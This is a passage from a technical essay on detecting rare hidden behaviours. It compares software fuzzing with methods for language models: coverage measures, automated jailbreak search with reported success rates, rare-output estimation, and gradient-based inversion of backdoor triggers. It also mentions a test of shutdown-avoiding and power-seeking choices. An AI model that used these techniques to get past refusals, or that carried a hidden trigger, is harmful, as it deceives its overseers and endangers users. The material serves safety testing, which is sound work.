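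Real fuzzers don't know which position to change next. In the version Böhme and colleagues analyse, the fuzzer picks one of the four positions at random and puts a random character there. It changes "bill" to "ball" with probability 1/4 × 1/256, so each step takes 1,024 tries on average and the whole search takes 4,096. That is still about a million times fewer than blind guessing needs.

The fuzzer also needs a rule for how long to spend on each input in the queue. If it makes 65,536 copies every time, the example takes about 262,000 tests. Böhme and colleagues modified AFL to start with a few copies, make more each time it returns to the same input, and make fewer for inputs that run the same code as many others. When ordinary AFL ran for ten minutes on one real program, only one test followed each of the rarest 30% of paths through the code, while between 1,000 and 100,000 tests followed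 each of the most common 10%. The modified fuzzer found nine vulnerabilities in a widely used set of programming tools, including three that AFL missed in eight runs of 24 hours.

A small change to the program makes the search harder. In an example by Godefroid, the program checks all four characters separately, counts the matches and crashes when the count reaches four. Each match runs its own line of code, so a fuzzer quickly finds inputs with one correct letter, such as "bood" and "gaod". But "baod", which has two correct letters, causes no jump that those inputs haven't already caused. A fuzzer that records only single jumps and has kept both "bood" and "gaod" will discard "baod", because it doesn't count a new combination of matches as new code.

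### Programs that hide their progress

Many programs compare several characters in one step. If the example program did this, it would run the same code on "bad?" as on "zzzz", and the fuzzer would again have to guess blindly. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that looks for the eight-character header "MAGICHDR", which a random input matches once in 2⁶⁴ tries.

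One remedy is AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, which rewrites the program before testing so that it compares long values one byte at a time. The eight-character header then takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, because each correct byte leads to new code.

Aschermann and colleagues found a shortcut using a tool that records both values in each comparison during a single run. If the program compares "TestSeed", which came from the input, with "MAGICHDR", the tool copies "MAGICHDR" into the input and tries again. This works because programs often use parts of their input almost unchanged. In a standard collection of programs, the tool found all but two of the 2,265 listed planted bugs, and another 335 that were not listed. It also found 65 new bugs in real software.

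Checksums are harder to get past. A checksum is a number that a program calculates from the rest of a file to detect damage, so almost any change to the file makes the stored checksum wrong. Because a checksum can't be partly correct, the tool has no partial progress to build on. It therefore disables the check, fuzzes the code behind it, and corrects the checksum in any input worth keeping.

A third approach is to work out the right input by logic. In *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, Godefroid describes a method that runs the program on an ordinary input, records the condition at each branch and uses a solver to find an input that would reverse one of them. For the counting program, the input "good" gives four conditions: the first character is not "b", the second is not "a", and so on. Reversing them one at a time produces "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!", and repeating the process on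 the results leads to "bad!". The program has only 16 paths, one for each set of matching letters. The number of values per condition no longer matters, although each extra condition still doubles the number of paths. In *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report that this kind of testing found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7.

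All these methods depend on finding where the program makes the comparison, but a language model has no such place. It runs essentially the same sequence of calculations on every prompt, so ordinary code coverage reaches its maximum almost immediately.

### More machines and fewer new bugs

A tester without a better signal can still buy more computing power. Böhme and Falk estimated how much that helps, using almost 300 open-source programs, two fuzzers and over four years of processor time. They calculated the results for larger fleets of machines without running those fleets, assuming, for example, that eight machines would have found a bug in 45 minutes if one found it in six hours.

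More machines can find the same bugs much faster. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional bugs takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling added only about the same number of new bugs as the last. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds five new bugs by using 100 times as many machines. To find the next five, it would need at least another hundredfold increase.

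Their explanation is that a few bugs are common and a great many are extremely rare. In their simulation, each bug was about half as likely to be found as the one before it, so doubling the number of tests was enough to find roughly one more. The pattern would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally rare.

Joint conditions produce the same kind of distribution. Suppose the assistant in the running example had one strict hidden behaviour of each order. Random prompts would trigger them at rates of 1 in 5, 1 in 25, 1 in 125 and so on, so each fivefold increase in the number of prompts would reveal about one more behaviour.

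These estimates are optimistic because they assume every machine can immediately use the others' discoveries. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that did not share their queues gained little more from running in parallel than 32 fuzzers with no coverage signal. Several practitioners who commented on the results, including Aschermann, thought better feedback would help more than extra machines. Aschermann estimated that it could reduce the resources needed by orders of magnitude.

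### What could count as new code in a neural network

Since 2017, researchers have tried to find an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. The simplest measure is *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's neurons (its individual computing units) that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Other measures count the neurons that are among the most active in their layer, or group a layer's outputs into clusters and count the clusters. A fuzzer can keep any input that raises the chosen measure.

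Neuron coverage has the same weakness as the fuzzer on the counting program. If the assistant had one neuron each for French, doctors and spreadsheets, three separate prompts could each activate one, giving full coverage of those neurons without triggering the hidden behaviour. A nonsense prompt might also raise coverage by activating many unusual neurons, without revealing any fault. Higher neuron coverage therefore doesn't necessarily expose more faults.

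DeepCT, a method from 2018, was an attempt to fix the first problem by borrowing from combinatorial testing. It treats each neuron in a layer as an on-off factor and measures how many t-way combinations of neurons the tests have produced. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 34 million settings of pairs and 92 billion of triples. Sixteen tests would cover all the pairs if the tester could switch neurons on and off directly, but she can only write prompts, and there may be combinations that no prompt can produce. Chip testers have the same difficulty with signals inside a circuit. A combination of neurons is also useful only if it corresponds to the conditions that matter, and there may be no single neuron for French or for a doctor.

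Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested several of these measures on jailbreak prompts. Some measures were impractical at this scale because they need the range of each neuron's activity over all the training data, and storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. The other measures differed clearly between ordinary prompts and attacks, and a detector based on them classified prompts correctly 93.6% of the time on average.

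In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's activations for ordinary questions, harmful requests that it should refuse, and similar harmful requests with attack text added. The two kinds of harmful request fell into the same cluster in an early layer but had separated by the last layer. This suggests that the difference reflects how the model is about to respond, as well as the odd wording of the attacks. But the researchers already had the attacks, and recognising a known kind of attack from its activations is much easier than using coverage to find a hidden behaviour that no prompt has yet triggered.

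The link between coverage and faults is still uncertain. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They describe the idea that more coverage reveals more errors as an underlying assumption of the field, and list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the use of neuron coverage on large language models as largely unexplored. It examines coverage measures for single neurons and for combinations of neurons within and between layers.

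Some newer work measures concepts instead of neurons. *RACC* rates sets of prompts by the safety-related concepts they activate, both singly and in combination, and was consistently better than neuron-based measures at identifying high-quality jailbreak prompts. Combinations of concepts are closer to a tester's factors than combinations of neurons are. But a measure limited to safety concepts could miss a trigger made entirely of harmless features, such as French, doctors and spreadsheets.

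### Judges and learned choices of ingredients

Automated red-teaming usually takes its feedback from a judge's verdict on the target model's answers, whereas fuzzing checks whether an input reached new code. After each verdict, the AI model that writes the attacks may revise its prompt, store tactics that worked or receive further training on the results.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, applied this to a combinatorial problem. They started with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for getting past refusals, collected from the internet. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks a request and some tactics at random and tells an attacking model to combine them. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations.

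Their system learns which combinations to try. In each trial it draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a score for each combination from its estimated range and tries the combination with the highest score. Combinations with uncertain estimates sometimes get high scores, so the search keeps exploring. After the judge rules on the target's answer, the system updates the network's estimates. The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

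The network receives a numerical summary of each text's meaning, so a success with one request also raises its estimate for similar requests. When Zymet and colleagues used summaries that capture similarity of meaning less well, the system learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

They ran 10,000 trials against each of three open-weight models, using one request and one tactic at a time. They tried two settings, one that explored widely and one that concentrated on what had already worked. The table shows the share of trials in which the judge rated the attack a success.

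| Target | Random combinations | Wide exploration | Focus on past successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The focused setting more than doubled the number of successful attacks on Mistral-7B, from 2,521 to 5,673. But the number of different harmful requests among them rose only from 2,408 to 2,613, so most of the extra successes were new ways of making requests that had already worked. Wide exploration produced fewer successes than the focused setting but covered 3,021 different requests.

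The trained system also worked against other models. After training on Llama-3-70B, the focused version succeeded in 55.5% of trials against Mistral-7B, almost as often as the version trained on Mistral-7B. On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours, it obtained every behaviour from Mistral-7B and 93.4% from Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts at each. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 97.6% on Mistral-7B and 67.2% on Llama-3-70B.

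These are strong results, but the task is very different from finding a strict trigger. Although the space of combinations is huge, 9% to 25% of random ones succeed. Even against Llama-3-70B, the first 500 random trials would produce about 44 successes for the network to learn from.

### When the feedback vanishes

Suppose Zymet and colleagues' system searched for the hidden behaviour in the running example, with the 20 factors as its ingredients. After the first few hits, the network could learn to concentrate on French, doctors and spreadsheets, and the system would quickly find many more examples. But the first hit would take as long as in a random search. If the behaviour needed six conditions, 10,000 random trials would have a 53% chance of producing no hits, which would leave the network with nothing to learn from.

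Let s(x) be what the tester records after prompt x, such as the judge's verdict or a score out of ten. Before the first hit, s(x) gives no clue to the trigger if every prompt that misses at least one condition produces the same probability distribution of s(x) whichever trigger the model has. A run of failures then rules out the combinations in those prompts but does not favour any of the remaining combinations over the others.

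Even then, scores can vary between prompts. For example, a judge may give higher scores to prompts from students because the model has some ordinary weakness there. An adaptive search will then favour prompts from students, even though those scores have nothing to do with the trigger. If only one prompt in 20 ends up coming from a doctor, instead of the one in five that random choice would give, the tester will need 1,497 prompts for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour instead of 373.

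Feedback can also start too late. Suppose a trigger has six conditions, and the behaviour sometimes appears when exactly one is missing but never when more are. A random prompt meets at least five of the six only once in 625 tries on average, and until then the search has no feedback to guide it. The problem would be as easy as the four-character check only if the score rose with each condition met, starting with the first.

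Whether a tester can detect partial progress also depends on what they can record. In the policy-advice model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained, meeting one condition changed the activations but not the answers. A judge who reads only the answers would see no partial progress, but someone with white-box access might.

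## Estimating the probability of behaviour that no test has shown

A tester who cannot find a trigger may still be able to estimate how often users will meet it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Conversely, a search sometimes finds a trigger so odd that no user will ever type it.

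The rule of three uses only the number of tests without a failure. A more informative estimate needs further evidence, such as other rare behaviours that did appear, or prompts that nearly caused a failure.

Suppose that French, doctors and spreadsheets each appear independently in 1% of real prompts, so that one prompt in a million triggers the false figure in the running example. The main experiments with these methods did not use triggers made of several separate conditions, so we can only infer from how each method works how well it would work on a strict or fuzzy version of this trigger.

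### Behaviours seen exactly once

Alan Turing and I.J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened before, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects with their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Take any one test and ask whether its result would have been new if it had come last. It would have been new only if no other test produced the same result. If *f₁* results appeared exactly once in *n* tests, the share of tests that pass this check is

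f₁ / n

and the next test has about the same chance of showing something new.

Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) applied this *Good–Turing estimate* to fuzzing. He ran AFL on a library for reading JPEG images and counted each path through the code as a separate behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, which lowered the estimate to 0.8 in a million. A previously unseen crash would also count as a new behaviour, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

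If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower limit for crashes alone after 12 hours, about 0.05 in a million. But AFL makes new inputs by changing earlier ones, so its chance of finding a particular error rises as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for independent tests substantially underestimate the risk in this kind of fuzzing.

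Counting pieces of code instead of whole paths causes the opposite error, an overestimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single test reaches 23 new pieces, so the estimated probability is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead counted the tests that contained at least one piece seen only once, which cut the median error to a fifth on eight real programs.

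Rushby raised an objection in 1992 that applies to all such estimates. He argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may do something entirely different on the next input. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) replies that modern estimators don't assume continuity. Böhme accepts that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but says that typical programs don't look like that. Planting a strict trigger creates a branch of this kind.

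To apply the estimate to the assistant, a tester would sort its answers into kinds and count the kinds seen only once. Suppose she runs a million prompts. With a strict trigger, there is a 37% chance that none of them sets off the false figure. If none does, the count is the same as for a model with no trigger, and the estimate is zero as long as every other kind of answer has appeared at least twice. The rule of three is safer here because it still allows a rate of up to 3 in a million. A fuzzy trigger could raise the estimate if near misses produced odd answers of their own, such as a figure in the wrong unit, and some of these appeared only once.

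### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never produced bad behaviour may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these elicitation probabilities to forecast what would happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They convert each query's elicitation probability *p* to a score:

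ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many kinds of random quantity, the extreme values follow one of a few standard patterns. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues expect here, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along a straight line, at least among the highest scores:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, which they convert back to a probability:

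ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60, for 100,000.

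To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. For most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes a single run of the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

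Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

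The forecasts also worked for more ordinary use. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions with some answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average.

In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start sending a different kind of query.

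The forecast can work for a fuzzy trigger. Of 10,000 real prompts, about 294 would meet exactly one of the three conditions and three would meet exactly two. If the false figure appears once in 10,000 answers when one condition holds and once in 100 when two do, the ten highest scores come from the three prompts with two conditions and seven of those with one. Extending a line through these scores gives a forecast that the worst of ten million prompts will produce the false figure roughly 90% of the time, although the tester has probably never tried a prompt with all three conditions.

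With a strict trigger, those 297 prompts would all have an elicitation probability of zero, which has no finite score. If the assistant sometimes gives false figures for unrelated reasons, the line will fit those instead. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for how often this matters. If a share ε of all prompts belongs to a separate, rare group, the chance that *m* test prompts include none of the group while *N* prompts in real use include at least one is

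(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If one prompt in a million belongs to a particular group, there is a 99% chance that a test of 10,000 prompts will include none from the group and that ten million real prompts will include at least one. The forecast would then be based only on other prompts. If the test happens to include one or two prompts from the group, the line fitted to make the forecast can change completely.

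### Rare answers to a single prompt

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples. When Jones and colleagues looked for any useful instructions instead of one specific answer, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why a few answers aren't enough. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

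They reduced the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. They altered the model's activations to make it less safe and sampled from this altered version. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original, it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. If half the altered model's answers are of this kind, the estimate for the original is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

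Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of the behaviour by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. The problem is worse for a strict trigger, where the behaviour never occurs unless every condition is met. If the trigger is a French-speaking doctor with a spreadsheet, the correct estimate without the spreadsheet is zero, and measuring it more precisely would not show that adding a spreadsheet produces the behaviour.

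### Rare prompts in small models

To estimate how often a trigger occurs, the tester has to sample prompts as well as answers. Wu and Hilton call this *low-probability estimation*. They suggest, for example, using it on a model that behaves well only on prompts it classifies as training. The tester would choose a range of prompts broad enough to give every real prompt some chance of appearing, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic.

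Their experiments were much simpler. They used models with one, two or four layers, fed them random tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. For each of eight kinds of input, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random samples to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

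Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to the input. In the running example, the tester could write prompts in which each of the three conditions holds half the time instead of 1% of the time. One prompt in eight would then set off the false figure. Weighting each hit by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million, and averaging over all the prompts would give the correct rate of one in a million. But this works only if the tester knows which values to favour. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients to find which tokens make the target output more likely. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations. Wu and Hilton point out that these methods are at least as hard as finding a trigger, because they have to produce inputs that set off the behaviour.

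Another of their methods needs no such input. It records the model's final activations for each random input and splits them into a part that pushes towards the target output and a remainder. It then combines each of these parts with every remainder, so that 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

This could work well for the three-part trigger if the conditions acted separately on the activations. Suppose French affects one part of the activations, and a doctor with a spreadsheet affects the other. Among 65,536 random prompts, about 655 would be in French and six or seven would come from a doctor with a spreadsheet. Probably no prompt would meet both conditions, but about 4,300 of the recombined activations, or one in a million, would reflect both. The calculation is right only if the two parts are independent.

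### Nine steps of one in ten

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is hopeless to sample directly, since a 95% chance of seeing it once takes 3 billion tries. If nine intermediate levels lead up to it, and a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, the probability is

1/10 × 1/10 × … × 1/10 (nine times) = 10⁻⁹

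The tester can estimate each factor from a modest number of samples. She starts with 2,000, scores each by how close it comes to the event, and keeps the best 200. The lowest score among those 200 becomes the level. She copies the 200 until she has 2,000 again and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level. Then she repeats the process with a higher level. After nine rounds she has scored 18,000 samples, plus the small changes.

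Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting on Wu and Hilton's models. They change the activations just before the output instead of the text, because activations can be changed in smaller steps than words. The score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. They keep the best 40% of samples at each level, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Each of the 2,000 samples gets 900 proposed changes per level, or about 41 million in total, but each change requires running only the last step of the model. To keep the activations realistic, they fit a probability distribution to 65,536 real ones and favour changes that produce activations likely under that distribution.

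Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to answers while the model is writing them. Their method shifts samples towards partial answers whose activations suggest that harm is more likely. It was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models.

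### Zeros and overestimates

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with three of Wu and Hilton's methods on the same range of probabilities, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The table gives each method's average error on a scale that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 225 | 443 | 707 |
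| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

For the rarest tokens, the two importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the target, so they estimated its probability as zero. Recombining activations avoided estimates of zero but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave closer estimates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it took 300 to 400 times as long as recombining.

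Wu and Hilton had ranked the methods the other way round, with importance sampling ahead of recombined activations. They adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. A tester can't make this adjustment when the true probability is unknown. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

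The ranking depends on whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. On a scale that penalises underestimates heavily, recombining did much better than splitting. Its average error was 8 on the one-layer model, compared with 670 for splitting, and 857 on the four-layer model, compared with 4,547. A tester worried about catastrophe might accept estimates that are too high, but a method that overestimates everything also makes safe models look dangerous.

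Some of the measured error comes from noise in the "true" probabilities, which are themselves estimated by sampling. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimate is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, splitting no longer beat recombining on every model, although it still did better on the rarest remaining tokens.

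The method's worst failures came from the distribution fitted to the activations. On inputs made of random hexadecimal characters, the researchers estimated the probabilities of 12 tokens under different assumptions about how common extreme activations are. When they assumed a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share fell to 8% with their usual distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and to zero with one that allows for even more. A tester who didn't know the true probabilities would have had no direct way to tell which distribution was right. The sampler can also produce activations that no real text would.

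### When nothing lies between ordinary prompts and the trigger

Splitting needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to the event. For a fuzzy trigger, the tester could use the chance of a false figure as that score. About 3% of real prompts meet at least one of the three conditions, 1% of those meet at least two, and 0.34% of those meet all three, so about one prompt in a million meets all three. With 2,000 prompts at each level, about 59 would pass the first, 20 the second and seven the third. The tester would need 6,000 prompts, plus those she tries while altering the copies, instead of 3 million.

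If the trigger is strict and the score is based only on answers, every prompt gets the same score except the one in a million that meets all three conditions. Splitting then has no intermediate level to use, so its three steps become one and it does no better than random sampling, with a 0.2% chance that 2,000 prompts include a hit.

A model's activations may vary even when its answers don't. A model could add up separate contributions from French, the doctor and the spreadsheet and give the false figure only when the total passes a threshold. The false figure would then appear only when all three conditions were met, but each condition would move the activations closer to the threshold. Splitting and recombining could both make use of that movement. The policy-advice model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained gives some reason for hope, since each of its conditions affected the activations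 separately. But those effects may not have influenced the model's choice of words.

Training on near misses works against this. Each counter-example makes the normal answer more likely when a condition is missing, and enough of them could leave near misses no closer to producing the false figure than any other prompt. The activations that produce the false figure would then form a separate group, which a sample of 65,536 random prompts has only a 6% chance of including. An estimator fitted to the other activations would return the same number for a model with no trigger. The hash function is easy to estimate because we can assume that nobody has arranged for one input to be special, and a planted trigger violates that assumption.

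## Searching for a trigger with gradients

A tester with white-box access can use gradients to see how a small change to the prompt would alter the probability of each possible answer. In trigger inversion, she uses this to work backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that sets it off. This works only if some small change makes the behaviour more likely, and with a strict trigger there may be no such change.

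### From a suspected output to a trigger

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The tester chooses an output *y* that she suspects, such as a particular sentence or label.
2. She collects *n* ordinary prompts that do not produce it and adds the same text *z* to each.
3. She calculates a loss, which is high when the added text rarely produces the output and close to zero when it almost always does:

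   L(z) = −(1/n) × [ln P(y | x₁ + z) + … + ln P(y | xₙ + z)]

4. She changes *z* to lower the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

Here P(y | x₁ + z) is the probability that the model outputs *y* when the text *z* is added to the first prompt, *x*₁. The tester uses many prompts because a text that works on only one may depend on a quirk of that prompt.

A tester who can measure the loss can detect progress that is too small to notice in the model's answers. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of the target output from one in ten billion to one in a billion, a black-box tester would have to sample billions of answers to notice. The same change lowers the loss by 2.3, which a tester with access to the loss can measure by running the model once on each prompt.

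### Patches on images

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, applied this method in 2019 to image classifiers with planted backdoors. For example, one classifier assigned the same label to any traffic sign with a small white square in the corner. The search has to find which pixels to cover and with what colours. For each pixel, it adjusts a colour Δ and a mask value *m* between 0 and 1:

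new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

The loss is the classification error plus λ times the sum of all the mask values, where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of images.

The researchers did not know which label the backdoor produced, so they ran the search once for every label. A large enough patch can make a classifier choose almost any label, but a backdoor lets a smaller patch produce its target label. They therefore flagged any label whose patch was unusually small compared with the others. This identified all six infected models and none of the matching clean ones, but it also flagged 23 uninfected labels in one infected model and one in another.

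The patches Neural Cleanse found were often smaller than the planted triggers. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, the patch had a size of 12, while the original covered 16 pixels. In a face-recognition model infected by another method, the patch had a size of 311 instead of 3,481 and appeared in a different place. Inversion finds a pattern that is enough to set off the behaviour, which can be much smaller than the attacker's trigger. If the behaviour requires every condition to be met, however, the search has to find them all. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse failed to find either the trigger or the target label when an image backdoor needed several parts to appear together.

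### Words have no values in between

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The tester can calculate gradients for those numbers, but almost no such list matches a real token.

*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a model from TrojAI, a series of backdoor-detection contests, that misclassified sentences containing the word "immensity". A search among embeddings found one that caused misclassification in all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so in only 25% of them. A tester can still use such an embedding as evidence of a backdoor, even if she cannot turn it into text.

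Alternatively, she can treat each unknown token as a mixture, such as 60% one token and 40% another, and gradually push it towards a single token. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) describes one such method, DBS, and shows that the loss becomes harder to search as the mixture gets closer to a single token.

Mixing tokens separately can also produce nonsense. The model in the TrojAI example splits "immensity" into three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". A search over separate tokens returned "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues instead mixed whole words from a list of 7,000, so that the three tokens of "immensity" were weighted together. This search recovered the trigger. In one round of the contest, their scanner classified 90.7% of models correctly with whole words and 81.9% with separate tokens.

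Another approach keeps real tokens throughout and uses gradients only to choose which swaps to try. If *e* is the embedding of the current token and *e′* that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current token. A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, use the formula to update their candidate triggers. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is often inaccurate for a jump between two words, so many methods run the model on the most promising swaps before choosing one.

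### Two models with the same trigger

Whether any of this helps with a joint condition depends on how the network combines the conditions. In the running example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the message is in French, the user is a doctor and the tool is a spreadsheet, and 0 otherwise. Two models calculate the log-odds of the false figure, ln(p / (1 − p)), in different ways:

Model A: 10 × (a + b + c − 2.5)

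Model B: −25 + 30 × max(0, a + b + c − 2)

With all three conditions, both models have log-odds of 5 and give the false figure with probability 0.993.

| Conditions met | Probability in A | Log-loss in A | Probability in B | Log-loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 72 billion | 25 | 1 in 72 billion | 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 million | 15 | 1 in 72 billion | 25 |
| 2 | 1 in 149 | 5 | 1 in 72 billion | 25 |
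| 3 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

To use gradients, the tester lets *a*, *b* and *c* take values between 0 and 1, as with the mixtures of tokens. In model A, raising any of them by 0.1 lowers the log-loss by about 1, even when the other two are zero. The 17 irrelevant factors have no effect, so a single gradient calculation identifies all three conditions, whereas a random search needs 373 prompts.

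In model B, the slope is zero until the sum passes 2. If the tester starts from a prompt that meets none of the conditions, all 80 possible changes to a single factor score zero, so she can't use the gradient to choose between them.

She could instead start from many prompts. About 13 in 125 random prompts meet at least two conditions, and in those, slightly increasing the missing one lowers the loss. She would need 28 starting prompts for a 95% chance of success. But a model with log-odds of −25 + 60 × max(0, a + b + c − 2.5) gives exactly the same answers as B to every real prompt, and its slope is still zero when two conditions hold.

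A strict trigger can still have a slope for gradients to follow. Model A is slightly fuzzy, because it gives the false figure once in 149 answers when only two conditions hold. If its log-odds were 30 × (a + b + c) − 85, it would be at least as strict as model B and still have a slope everywhere. Gradients therefore help only if the network implements the trigger in a way that leaves a slope, and the tester cannot tell from the answers whether it does.

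Training on near misses does not determine which form the network takes. Once the probability of a false figure on those prompts is 1 in 72 billion, lowering it further barely changes the training loss, so both forms fit the data almost equally well. Language models mostly use smoother functions than the max in model B, so the slope is rarely exactly zero, but it may still be too small to stand out among the many other ways of lowering the loss.

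Even in model B, the sum a + b + c rises with each condition met, but the last step of the calculation keeps that rise from showing in the output. A tester who read the sum directly could see progress that doesn't appear in the output's gradient.

### Two competitions

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received the exact harmful outputs planted in a set of models and had to find the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of GCG, which uses gradients to rank token swaps. Its best run found text that produced the harmful output 98.7% of the time, but the text scored only 0.167 for overlap with the planted triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences, which shared a few words with the triggers by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also found that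 recovering the planted triggers was much harder than producing the outputs.

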